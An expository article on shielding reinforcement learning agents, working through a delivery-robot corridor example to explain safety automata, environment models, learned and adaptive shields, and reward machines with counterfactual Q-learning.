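# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with reward machines and observer models

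## Background: the agent, the environment, the reward and the safety rule

Shielding is a technique for making reinforcement learning safe. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A shield blocks any action after which the agent might no longer be able to avoid a forbidden outcome. Designers compute the shield from a model of how the environment changes and a safety rule, which states what must never happen. A system can combine a shield with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks which events have happened and sets the agent's reward accordingly. For instance, it can reward a delivery only if a pickup came before it.

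Shields entered reinforcement learning in 2017 and reward machines in 2018. Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) showed how to automatically construct a component that enforces a few critical properties on a running system. They tried it on two hardware benchmarks, with no learning involved. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attached such a component to a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines because an agent that can see the structure of its task learns faster than one that receives rewards from a black box, a reason that had little to do with safety.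 The two literatures have stayed largely separate, although the machines are closely related. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a 2026 lecture from a course that covers both, Alechina and Logan describe a shield as the same type of machine as a reward machine, except that it outputs sets of safe actions instead of rewards.

### The learning loop and the robot

At each discrete step, the agent observes the state of the environment, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward. This loop is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only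 on the present state and action. The agent does not know p or r at the start and has to discover both by acting.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The parcels are in cell 0, the desk is in cell 3, and cell 4 is a stairwell from which the robot does not return. The robot has three actions. "Left" always moves it one cell left, except in cell 0, where a wall stops it. "Stay" always keeps it in place. "Right" moves it one cell right with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1, except from cell 3, where it always ends in the stairwell.

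| Cell | What is there | Where "right" leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | parcels | cell 1 (0.9) or cell 2 (0.1) |
| 1 | nothing | cell 2 (0.9) or cell 3 (0.1) |
| 2 | nothing | cell 3 (0.9) or cell 4 (0.1) |
| 3 | the desk | cell 4 (1.0) |
| 4 | the stairwell | no way out |

The robot picks up a parcel in cell 0 and earns 1 for bringing it to the desk. Every other step earns 0, including a fall.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole run, and the standard figure is the discounted return

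G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward that follows the action at step t. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of this sum. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot, with a parcel on board, gets from cell 0 to the desk in three single-cell moves. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and its return is 0.9² = 0.81. Had it waited one step before setting off, the return would have been 0.729. Discounting makes an early delivery worth more than a late one, and so it favours "right", the only action that can send the robot down the stairs.

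### Labels, traces and history

For many purposes the exact state matters less than a few named events. A labelling function L maps each state to a label, the set of events that hold there. In the corridor, cell 0 has the label {at the pickup}, cell 3 has {at the desk}, cell 4 has {in the stairwell}, and cells 1 and 2 have the empty label {}. The 2018 labelling function takes only the state, as here, but in the longer treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*, it takes the old state, the action and the new state. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run. If the robot visits cells 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the trace of labels is {}, {at the pickup}, {}, {}, {at the desk}. If a rule also concerns actions, the trace lists them alongside the labels.

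That run ends with a reward of 1. If the robot had started in cell 1 and gone straight to cells 2 and 3, its last move would have had the same starting cell, action and destination, but a reward of 0, because there was no parcel to deliver. No function r(s, a, s′) over the five cells can produce both rewards. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history as well as the present state and action.

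Work on rewards that depend on history predates reward machines. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee earlier. Standard methods for computing optimal policies fail on such rewards, so the paper proposes adding the relevant history to the state. Doing this by hand takes some cleverness, especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small, and the paper gives an algorithm for it. A reward machine instead supplies the relevant history through its own state u. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, rewards that are non-Markovian over the environment states S become Markovian over the pairs (s, u). The system whose states are these pairs is called the product of the MDP and the reward machine. An agent that sees both s and u can learn with the ordinary algorithms.

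Safety rules divide the same way. "Never be in cell 4" is Markovian because the current state is enough to check it. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the other case with a hot-water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and whenever the controller opens or closes the inflow valve, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the controller may close the valve now depends on when it opened, which cannot be determined from the water level.

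### Automata, Mealy machines and two temporal operators

A finite automaton stores just enough history to check the safety rule. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a transition function that maps each state and input to the next state. A safety automaton also marks some of its states as safe, and a trace satisfies the rule if the automaton visits only safe states while reading it. Two states are enough for the corridor, "intact" and "fallen". The automaton stays in "intact" until it reads a label that contains "in the stairwell", then moves to "fallen", the unsafe state, and never leaves.

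A Mealy machine is a finite automaton with an output on every transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) sketch one for fetching coffee. In its first state, the machine gives no reward. The event "coffee" moves it to its second state, where reaching the office earns a reward. This small machine distinguishes an agent that arrives at the office with coffee from one that arrives without it.

People usually write safety rules as formulas of linear temporal logic and leave it to software to turn the formulas into automata. Two of its operators are enough here. G, "always", requires that something hold at every position of the trace from now on. The robot's rule is

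G ¬(in the stairwell)

where ¬ means "not". X, "next", looks one step ahead. With steps of one second, half of the valve rule reads

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the two steps after that, so it is open for at least three seconds. The other half is the same rule with "open" and "closed" exchanged.

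A requirement is a safety rule if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The robot eventually delivers a parcel" is not a safety rule, because a robot that has not yet delivered one could still do so later. Adding a deadline can turn such a requirement into a safety rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the requirement that a drone reach its target within 30 minutes as a safety property, since a drone that has not arrived by minute 30 has already violated it. According to Alechina and Logan, a formula always expresses a safety rule if it applies "not" only to single events and uses no temporal operators except X and G. Every such formula has an equivalent safety automaton, which is the form needed to construct a shield.

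### Why trial and error needs a limit

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) points out that an agent learning by trial and error, with no model of its environment, has to explore unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. A simulator can be restarted after an unsafe action, but a fall on a real staircase can destroy the robot.

A common exploration scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action that looks best so far. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent in the corridor has already learned that "right" is a mistake in cell 3. It will still choose "right" there with probability 0.1 × 1/3, or one time in thirty. Over a hundred decisions in that cell, the chance of at least one fall is about 97 percent.

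An agent can remain unsafe after exploration is switched off, because the policy that maximizes the reward may itself be dangerous. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 carrying the parcel, with a single delivery to make and γ = 0.9. Moving "right" reaches the desk with probability 0.9, so its expected return is 0.9. The robot could avoid any risk of falling down the stairwell by going back to cell 1 and repeatedly trying "right" from there until a two-cell slide ends at the desk, but the expected return would be only about 0.33. A perfectly trained agent will therefore take the one-in-ten chance of a fall, because doing so maximizes its expected return. Experiments show agents learning similar behavior. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward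 but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

A reward machine can penalize an unsafe step only after the agent has taken it. It can subtract something from the reward for each fall, for example. The full 2018 reward machine for the coffee task instead enters a state from which no further reward is possible once the agent has broken a decoration. Losing reward gives the agent a reason to behave differently next time, but it does not block the step that broke the decoration.

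This is the main argument for writing the task and the safety rule separately, the task as rewards to maximise and the rule as a constraint to enforce. Separation also helps when the two conflict. In the water tank, as Alechina and Logan observe, closing the valve at once may save energy, but the wear rule forbids it. With a single reward function, the outcome would depend on the relative size of two numbers. Writing them separately also keeps the safety problem small. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the model behind a shield can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. The robot's shield needs to model the stairwell and the sliding but not the parcels, and the same shield would still work if the desk moved to cell 2. The drawback is that a strict shield enforces its rule even where a small risk would be well worth taking, and in the corridor the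 difference between 0.9 and 0.33 suggests how large the loss can be.

### The four parts, and the word "observer"

The arrangement consists of a model, an observer, a shield and an agent. The model describes how the environment changes. Designers compute the shield from the model and the safety rule by finding the states from which the agent can still avoid the forbidden outcome. During a run, the shield gives the agent its allowed actions. The agent picks one and sends it to the environment, and the shield uses that choice to update its own state, q. The labelling function turns the environment's state into a label for both the observer and the shield. The observer, a reward machine, uses the label to update its state, u, and sends the agent u and a reward. A shield that provides the allowed actions before the agent chooses is a pre-shield ("preemptive" in the 2017 paper); a post-shield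 ("post-posed") replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Neither founding paper contains all four parts. Alshiekh and colleagues use the model, the shield and the agent, with an ordinary reward function, while Toro Icarte and colleagues use the observer and the agent. The parts fit together under the two papers' definitions because the shield and the observer can both read labels from the same MDP.

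From here on, "observer" means only the reward machine, which reads labels, tracks what has happened and gives rewards. It doesn't produce the labels or estimate hidden states. Other texts use the word differently. Alshiekh and colleagues first call the map from states to labels an "MDP observer function" and later in the same paper a labelling function; Alechina and Logan keep the first term. In control engineering, an observer is usually a state estimator, which infers a system's hidden state from sensor readings. Some shields rely on one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), for example, uses a state estimator to track all the states the system might be in. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "monitor" for the machine that holds the shield's own memory of the past.

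## The model: what the shield knows about how the world moves

A learning agent can do without a model because it learns from outcomes. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each pair of state and action and corrects that estimate after every step, without predicting where an action leads. A shield has to evaluate an action before the agent tries it, so it can't wait for the outcome. It also has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything wrong. Finding the last safe moment to brake requires some description of how the car moves.

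That description can be much smaller than the environment in which the agent learns. In the hot-water tank, the agent's task is to save energy, and the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The shield's model leaves out the heater and contains the water level, the valve and two facts about the flow: an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The agent still learns about the heater by trial and error. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the computation needed to construct a shield depends on the safety rule and this reduced model, so irrelevant detail in the environment does not add to it.

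The corridor robot's model can leave out parcels only because carrying one doesn't change how the robot moves. If a heavy parcel made the robot slide further, the model would have to include the load.

### When a model counts as correct

Alshiekh and colleagues call such a reduced model an abstraction. Formally, it is a safety automaton

(M, m₀, A × Λ, δ, F)

with a finite set M of states, a start state m₀, a transition function δ and a set F of accepted states. Its inputs are pairs of an action from A and a label from Λ. The automaton is a correct abstraction of an MDP if, for every sequence of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, … that the MDP can produce, the run

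m_{i+1} = δ(m_i, (a_i, L(s_i)))

never leaves F. In other words, the automaton accepts everything the real environment can do. It may accept more. Probabilities play no part in the definition, so an outcome that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as one that occurs every time. Leaving F does not mean that something dangerous has happened, as it would in the automaton for a safety rule. It means that something has happened which the model rules out.

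Labels that are too coarse can make the shield block harmless moves. Cells 1 and 2 of the corridor both have the empty label, so after a move right from cell 0, an automaton that reads only these labels cannot distinguish a normal step from a slide. The shield would have to allow for cell 2 and block the next "right", even when the robot is in cell 1, where the move is harmless. Suppose the designers add the cell number to each label. Each state of the automaton can then list the cells where the robot may be next. After "right" in cell 1, for example, the automaton is in the state "2 or 3". A label from either cell keeps it in F, and any other label takes it out of F.

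Suppose the designers watched the robot move right from cell 2 twenty times and never saw it slide. The chance of that is about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). They conclude that the move always ends at the desk, so their model omits the real trace that leads into the stairwell. The resulting shield allows "right" in cell 2, and one such move in ten destroys the robot.

A gap in the model can also be dangerous when the missing event is harmless. The designers compute the shield by solving a game between the agent and the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent as soon as the environment departs from the model. Without this convention, the environment could win by moving the robot from cell 0 straight into the stairwell, and the shield would have no action left to allow. But their definitions also merge all positions after a departure into a single "paradise state",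 in which every action is allowed and the shield's guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the model is right about cell 2 but omits the slide from cell 1 to the desk. The first time the robot slides safely to the desk, the game enters the paradise state, and from then on the shield allows "right" at the desk, even though that move always ends in the stairwell. A designer could make the system stop when it detects a departure, since the departure proves the model wrong.

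If the model includes traces that never occur, the shield stays safe but restricts the agent more than necessary. In the water tank, the level must stay below 100 litres, and an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. If the designers had cautiously assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the limit would have been 90. If the real valve lets in 3 litres per second but the model assumes 2, opening it at 93 can bring the level to 102. An automaton that accepts every trace also satisfies the definition, but it is useless because it allows any action to be followed by a fall. The designer wants the smallest set of traces that is certain to contain all the real ones.

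### Opponents, probabilities and several players

An adversarial model lists the possible outcomes of each action. The shield assumes an opponent chooses among them, so the designer doesn't need to know how likely each one is. For example, the shield blocks "right" in cell 2 whether the robot slides once in ten moves or once in a million.

A probabilistic model, usually an MDP, adds the probability of each outcome. The shield can then assign each action a risk, which is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and behaves as safely as possible from then on. "Right" in cell 2 has a risk of 0.1, the chance of a slide, because a robot that reaches the desk can stay there indefinitely. The designer sets a threshold, and the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds it. This requires accurate probabilities. If the threshold is 0.05 and the designer mistakenly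 writes 0.01 for the chance of a slide, the shield allows the move. Some models reduce this danger by giving a range for each probability.

Suppose someone also drives a cleaning cart through the corridor. The designers have measured how often the robot slides, but they know nothing about the driver. In a stochastic multiplayer game, they can keep the 0.1 probability of a slide and treat the cart as an opponent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes shields for such games. The safety rule names the players whose actions the shield controls, and the shield assumes that all the others choose the moves that are worst for safety. Designers who want a worst-case guarantee can also model random events as an opponent's moves.

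| Model | What the designer supplies | Treatment of the slide in cell 2 | What makes the model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the possible outcomes of each action | an opponent can always cause it | a missing outcome |
| Probabilistic | outcomes and their probabilities | it happens with probability 0.1 | a missing outcome or a wrong probability |
| Several players | outcomes, probabilities and who controls which moves | it happens with probability 0.1, while the cart does its worst | either of these errors, or a missing player |

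### Connecting a simulator to a symbolic model

Most reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator, and a simulator is not yet a model from which anyone can compute a shield. It produces one outcome at a time, while the shield's designer needs all of them. TempestPy, the Python library that Pranger and Könighofer presented in June 2026, therefore works with two descriptions of the same environment. The agent trains in a simulator that uses Gymnasium, a common Python interface for reinforcement learning. The shield comes from a second description in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, in which the dangerous move in the corridor takes one line:

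`[right] cell=2 -> 0.9:(cell'=3) + 0.1:(cell'=4);`

At each step, a translation function, τ, takes the simulator's output and returns a value for every variable in the PRISM model. For example, the output might show that a robot is 2.37 metres along the corridor, has a half-full battery and is carrying a parcel. If each cell is one metre long, τ returns `{"cell": 2}` and discards the rest. TempestPy looks up this state in a table of risks and gives the agent its allowed actions. A mistake in τ is as serious as a mistake in the model. If τ returns cell 1 while the robot is in cell 2, the shield allows "right".

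The user has to write the PRISM model, the safety rule, the threshold and τ. A post-shield also needs a function that picks the replacement action. In the paper's example, the rule is the query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which returns the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. The user can change the threshold later without repeating this computation, because the library stores the risks themselves.

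Writing the model remains the hard part. Pranger and Könighofer have automated it for one family of environments, MiniGridSafe, an extension of the MiniGrid library in which agents move around small grids. The software generates the PRISM model from the grid's definition, so the two agree by construction and the user does not have to write τ. If a grid contains adversaries, the generated model lets them make their worst moves, although the adversary in the paper's demonstration follows a fixed patrol route. For any other simulator, the user has to keep the model and the simulator in agreement. TempestPy also works with models that list every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. The researchers plan to lift this restriction and to add automatic translations for robotics simulators.

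### Measuring unknown quantities during the run

Sometimes designers know the form of the equations that govern a system but not all the numbers in them. They could assume the worst values, but the shield would then be very cautious. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how a shield can start out cautious and become more permissive as measurements of the system come in.

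One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ

where θ > 0 and φ are unknown constants. The shield works with a lower bound θ_low on θ and an upper bound φ_high on φ. If B is the strongest braking the agent can command, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. From position x and speed v it can therefore stop in time if

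x + v² / (2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e

and the shield allows only commands that keep this inequality true. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With θ_low = 0.5 and φ_high = 0.1, the shield has to reserve 500 metres for braking. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9 and lower φ_high to 0.05, about 235 metres are enough.

At any moment the shield must be safe in every environment compatible with the current bounds. If the lower bound on θ is 0.5, the shield must allow for both a train with θ = 0.6 and one with θ = 0.95. Once the bound rises to 0.9, it no longer has to allow for the first. The designers prove the shield safe once, with the bounds as symbols, so during the run the software only has to insert the current numbers and check an inequality. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe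 one, so that learning more cannot by itself put the train in danger.

Noisy measurements make the bounds uncertain. A second example has a track of unknown slope, where f(x) is the extra acceleration at position x and changes by at most k per metre. Suppose the train has taken measurements ω_i at positions x_i, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. For any weights λ_i that add up to one, the bound

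f(x) ≤ Σ λ_i (ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + σ z_ε √(Σ λ_i²)

holds with probability at least 1 − ε. Here z_ε is the number of standard deviations that normal noise exceeds with probability ε. Spreading the weight over many measurements shrinks the last term, because independent errors partly cancel out. It also brings in measurements from further away, which increases the term with k. The agent can learn how best to strike this balance.

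Each new bound uses up some of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designers will tolerate. The paper suggests a figure such as one in a million. When too little of the budget is left, the shield keeps its old bounds. The choice of measurements and weights must not depend on the measured values, and no measurement may count in more than one control cycle. Otherwise, an agent could measure the slope repeatedly, keep only the most favourable result, and soon obtain a false bound. The shield cannot correct a wrong equation. If the brakes fade as they heat up, no constant θ and φ describe the train, and the proof does not apply.

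### Learning the model from traces

If the designers lack even the equations, they can try to learn a model from the agent's experience. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues alternate between exploring and modelling. Their first model has a single state, to which every action returns, so the first shield allows everything. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes while the software records the traces. The software then removes the rewards and reduces each state to what matters for safety. In their gridworlds, that is the type of terrain and which of the four neighbouring tiles contain pits. The IOALERGIA algorithm turns these traces into an MDP, a shield-synthesis program computes a new shield from it, and the agent explores for another 1,000 episodes. The researchers repeat the cycle 30 times.

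IOALERGIA first arranges the traces in a tree. Traces that begin the same way share a branch, and each edge has a count of the traces that pass along it. At this stage, the tree can model only sequences that the agent has experienced. To generalise, the algorithm compares pairs of nodes and merges them if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the observations that follow. For example, if "up" led into a pit in 11 of 100 cases at one node and in 9 of 80 at another, the difference is well within chance. If their later observations also match, the two nodes become one state in which "up" leads into a pit with probability 20/180, or about 11 percent. Merging also creates loops, so a finite model can describe runs of any length.

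Some actions will be missing from the data, but the model still has to assign them an outcome. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the state as it is, so the shield lets the agent try it. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, they propose assuming that an untried action breaks the rule. Making that assumption from the start would prevent the agent from exploring at all.

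The experiments covered 24 slippery gridworlds, in three layouts of eight sizes each, and each experiment was repeated 30 times. The "zigzag" layout forces the agent to pass close to pits. In its three smallest versions, the learned shield made almost no difference. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. Shields also helped in the larger versions of a layout with walls. In the largest, shielded agents reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not done so after 30,000. In the third layout, where the pits lay further from the best paths, shields had hardly any effect.

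In the wall layout, the shield's benefit depended on the size of the learned model relative to the grid. In the small grids, the model had slightly more states than there were tiles, so it did not condense the environment. In the large grids, the model was smaller than the environment, and the shield helped more as the difference grew. The learned models were not always reliable. In the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training. The researchers suspect that some models missed some of the dangers. IOALERGIA approaches the true model only as the amount of data grows without limit, with no guarantee for any finite amount.

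In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also learn a model during training, but they assume that the environment is deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's own "action" are fixed. In their version of the water tank, inflow and outflow vary at random, but the shield can observe both, and together with the valve they determine the next level exactly. The slippery corridor would fit this scheme only if a sensor reported each slide as an event. Otherwise, taking the action "right" in cell 1 could lead to two different results, which the learning algorithm, RPNI, cannot represent.

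RPNI also builds a tree of traces and merges its nodes, but it uses no statistics and merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training, there is little data and so few contradictions. The algorithm therefore merges nodes that have little in common, and the shield blocks harmless actions. To prevent this, Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if the data contain a long enough sequence of events that follows both. Like Tappler and colleagues, they treat untried actions as safe during training. They prove that the shield enforces the safety rule if the learned model is a correct abstraction of the real system.

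They compared their shield with ordinary training and with an earlier method that learns a model without merging states. Across seven benchmarks, the dynamic shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced these episodes by about 77 percent in a car-racing game but only 20 percent in a grid with a second, randomly moving robot. Merging can also block useful actions. In that grid, agents trained with the shield completed 73 percent of their test episodes without undesired behaviour, compared with 80 percent for those trained without it. In a taxi game, the corresponding figures were 100 and 57 percent. Learning the model and updating the shield lengthened training by up to two and a half hours. The researchers had removed from the benchmarks all randomness that the shield could not observe, so these results provide little evidence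 about environments like the slippery gridworlds.

### Before the model is good

Both methods leave the agent unprotected at the start. In the zigzag grids of the fourth size and larger, the shielded agents' average return started at about −100, the penalty for falling into a pit, so nearly every early episode ended in a fall. A learned shield can reduce the number of violations but cannot prevent the first ones, as Tappler and colleagues acknowledge.

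Work published in 2026 narrows the gap, partly by again assuming some prior knowledge. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the designers know all the states and which transitions are possible, and learns only the probabilities. It explicitly addresses safety while the agent is still collecting data. In the corridor example, the designers would know that the robot can slide from cell 2 into the stairwell, but not how often. An adversarial shield could use that knowledge alone to block "right" in cell 2 from the first step. Learning the probabilities helps when such a shield is too strict to be useful. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tracks how uncertain the learned probabilities are and gives a high-confidence guarantee that holds throughout learning. In its experiments, shields that relied on a single estimate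 of each probability could violate the safety requirement.

For systems with unknown continuous dynamics, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A safe backup policy takes over when the agent's action might be unsafe. The designers have to compute this policy before the agent has learned anything.

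### Written rules in place of a finite model

When an agent uses a language model to operate websites, nobody can list every page that a click might open. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, instead check each action against written rules. They use GPT-4o to extract the rules from regulations and company handbooks and translate them into temporal logic. When the agent is about to delete data, for instance, the system retrieves the rules on deletion, gathers evidence about which of their conditions hold, and runs code to check each rule. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, it combines the results using learned weights to classify the action as safe or unsafe. On the researchers' own benchmark of attacked web agents, it classified about 91 percent of cases correctly and raised false alarms in 4.8 percent. In live tests on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it raised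 the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the rules from 22.8 to 50.7 percent. The system examines the proposed action and the history so far but does not compute what the website might do next, so it may allow an action that breaks no rule now but makes a violation unavoidable later.

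## The observer: a reward machine that reads events and pays rewards

The observer reads only labels, so it does not model movement and has no information about sliding or walls. The parcels are left out of the shield's model.

### The definition and the robot's machine

A reward machine for a set P of named events has five components:

(U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r)

U is a finite set of states and u₀ is the start state. F is a possibly empty set of terminal states, which end the task. The state-transition function δ_u takes the current state u and a label and returns the next state. The reward function δ_r takes the same two inputs and returns a number. Three events give eight possible labels, and the machine needs a transition for each label in every state, so designers usually write conditions that cover many labels at once, such as "contains 'at the desk'".

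Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, δ_r depends only on u and returns a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number. They use it for a simulated running robot that loses a little reward at every step for the force it applies to its joints. The labels don't include this force. A general machine with a single state can represent any Markovian reward function.

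The delivery robot needs only the simple version. Its reward machine starts in the state "empty-handed" and has no terminal states, so the robot can keep delivering parcels.

| State u | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty-handed | contains "at the pickup" | carrying | 0 |
| empty-handed | anything else | empty-handed | 0 |
| carrying | contains "at the desk" | empty-handed | 1 |
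| carrying | anything else | carrying | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 without a parcel and makes six moves.

| Step | Move | Label of the new cell | u before | u after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, from 1 to 3 | {at the desk} | empty-handed | empty-handed | 0 |
| 2 | left, from 3 to 2 | {} | empty-handed | empty-handed | 0 |
| 3 | left, from 2 to 1 | {} | empty-handed | empty-handed | 0 |
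| 4 | left, from 1 to 0 | {at the pickup} | empty-handed | carrying | 0 |
| 5 | right, from 0 to 1 | {} | carrying | carrying | 0 |
| 6 | right, from 1 to 3 | {at the desk} | carrying | empty-handed | 1 |

Steps 1 and 6 are the same move, a two-cell slide from cell 1 to the desk, but only step 6 earns a reward. A shield that blocks "right" in cells 2 and 3 would have allowed the whole run.

The machine reads its first label after the first move. A robot that starts in cell 0, next to the parcels, would therefore still be "empty-handed" when it leaves. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) avoids this by adding an empty step before the run, so that the label of the starting cell also causes a transition.

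### Why the reward is Markovian over pairs (s, u)

The product of the MDP and the reward machine is itself an MDP, in which the robot has the same actions as before. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δ_r(u, L(s′))

If the labelling function also uses the old state and the action, L(s, a, s′) replaces L(s′). Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all further rewards are 0.

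All the randomness comes from p, because the machine has exactly one next state for each label. If the robot is in (1, carrying) and moves "right", it reaches (2, carrying) with probability 0.9 and reward 0, or (3, empty-handed) with probability 0.1 and reward 1. From (1, empty-handed), the same action leads to (2, empty-handed) or (3, empty-handed), with reward 0 in both cases. The reward depends only on the pair, the action and the new pair. The corridor has ten pairs, but the robot can never be in (3, carrying), because it delivers the parcel when it arrives at the desk. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy over the pairs has the same expected return in the product as in the original task. A policy that is optimal for the product is therefore optimal for the task.

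This works only if the agent can see u. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested this in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. Their agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in order. Moving to C was correct after A and B but otherwise ended the task in failure, and the agent could not tell from its position which case applied. Agents that saw the machine's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes. Agents with the same task specification but no access to that state did not learn the task reliably. The agents that saw the state also received small rewards for progress, but these made little difference, since a version without them also succeeded.

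### Learning from steps that did not happen

Q-learning needs only a larger table to work on the product, with an estimate Q(s, u, a) for each combination of cell, machine state and action. The update after each step is

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. A larger table takes longer to fill. The robot must learn separately how to reach the desk with a parcel and without one, although its movements are the same in both cases.

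Counterfactual updates remove this duplication. After each real step, the software uses δ_u and δ_r to compute, for every machine state ū, what the next state and the reward would have been if the machine had been in ū. It then updates the table once for each ū, without the robot having to move again.

Take step 1 of the run above, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates at 0. The robot is empty-handed when it slides to the desk, so the ordinary update uses a reward of 0 and leaves Q(1, empty-handed, right) at 0. If the machine had been in "carrying", the label {at the desk} would have produced a reward of 1. The counterfactual update is therefore

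Q(1, carrying, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

The table now contains a useful estimate for carrying a parcel, although the robot has not yet picked one up. At step 5, when the robot sets off from cell 0 with its parcel, that estimate raises Q(0, carrying, right) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With ordinary Q-learning, the table would still contain only zeros at that point.

The method is sound because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves. A slide from cell 1 has probability 0.1 in either machine state, so the imagined experience occurs with the right frequency. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that Q-learning with counterfactual updates converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the load changed the probability of a slide, both s and the shield's model would have to include it. Otherwise,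 experience without a parcel would give false estimates for carrying one. The method also requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

The same paper describes two other ways to use the machine. One is a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as one for reaching the pickup and one for reaching the desk, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. The overall route can be poor because each lower-level policy completes its own part as fast as possible, regardless of what follows. For example, an agent fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is closer to the office.

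Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way, computed from the reward machine alone. In theory this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can reward failure. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.9 or 1.0 when it breaks a decoration, because the method must treat all terminal states alike, good or bad. This could mislead an agent that is still learning.

### What the first experiments measured

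In experiments published in 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues used learning algorithms that were standard at the time. In an office grid with four tasks, counterfactual updates quickly led to optimal behaviour, while ordinary Q-learning on the product was much slower. The gap was far larger in a crafting game with ten tasks, where rewards were rarer. The hierarchical method usually learned faster at first but then settled on worse policies. Reward shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual updates in the grids, but it made every method worse in a continuous world of moving balls.

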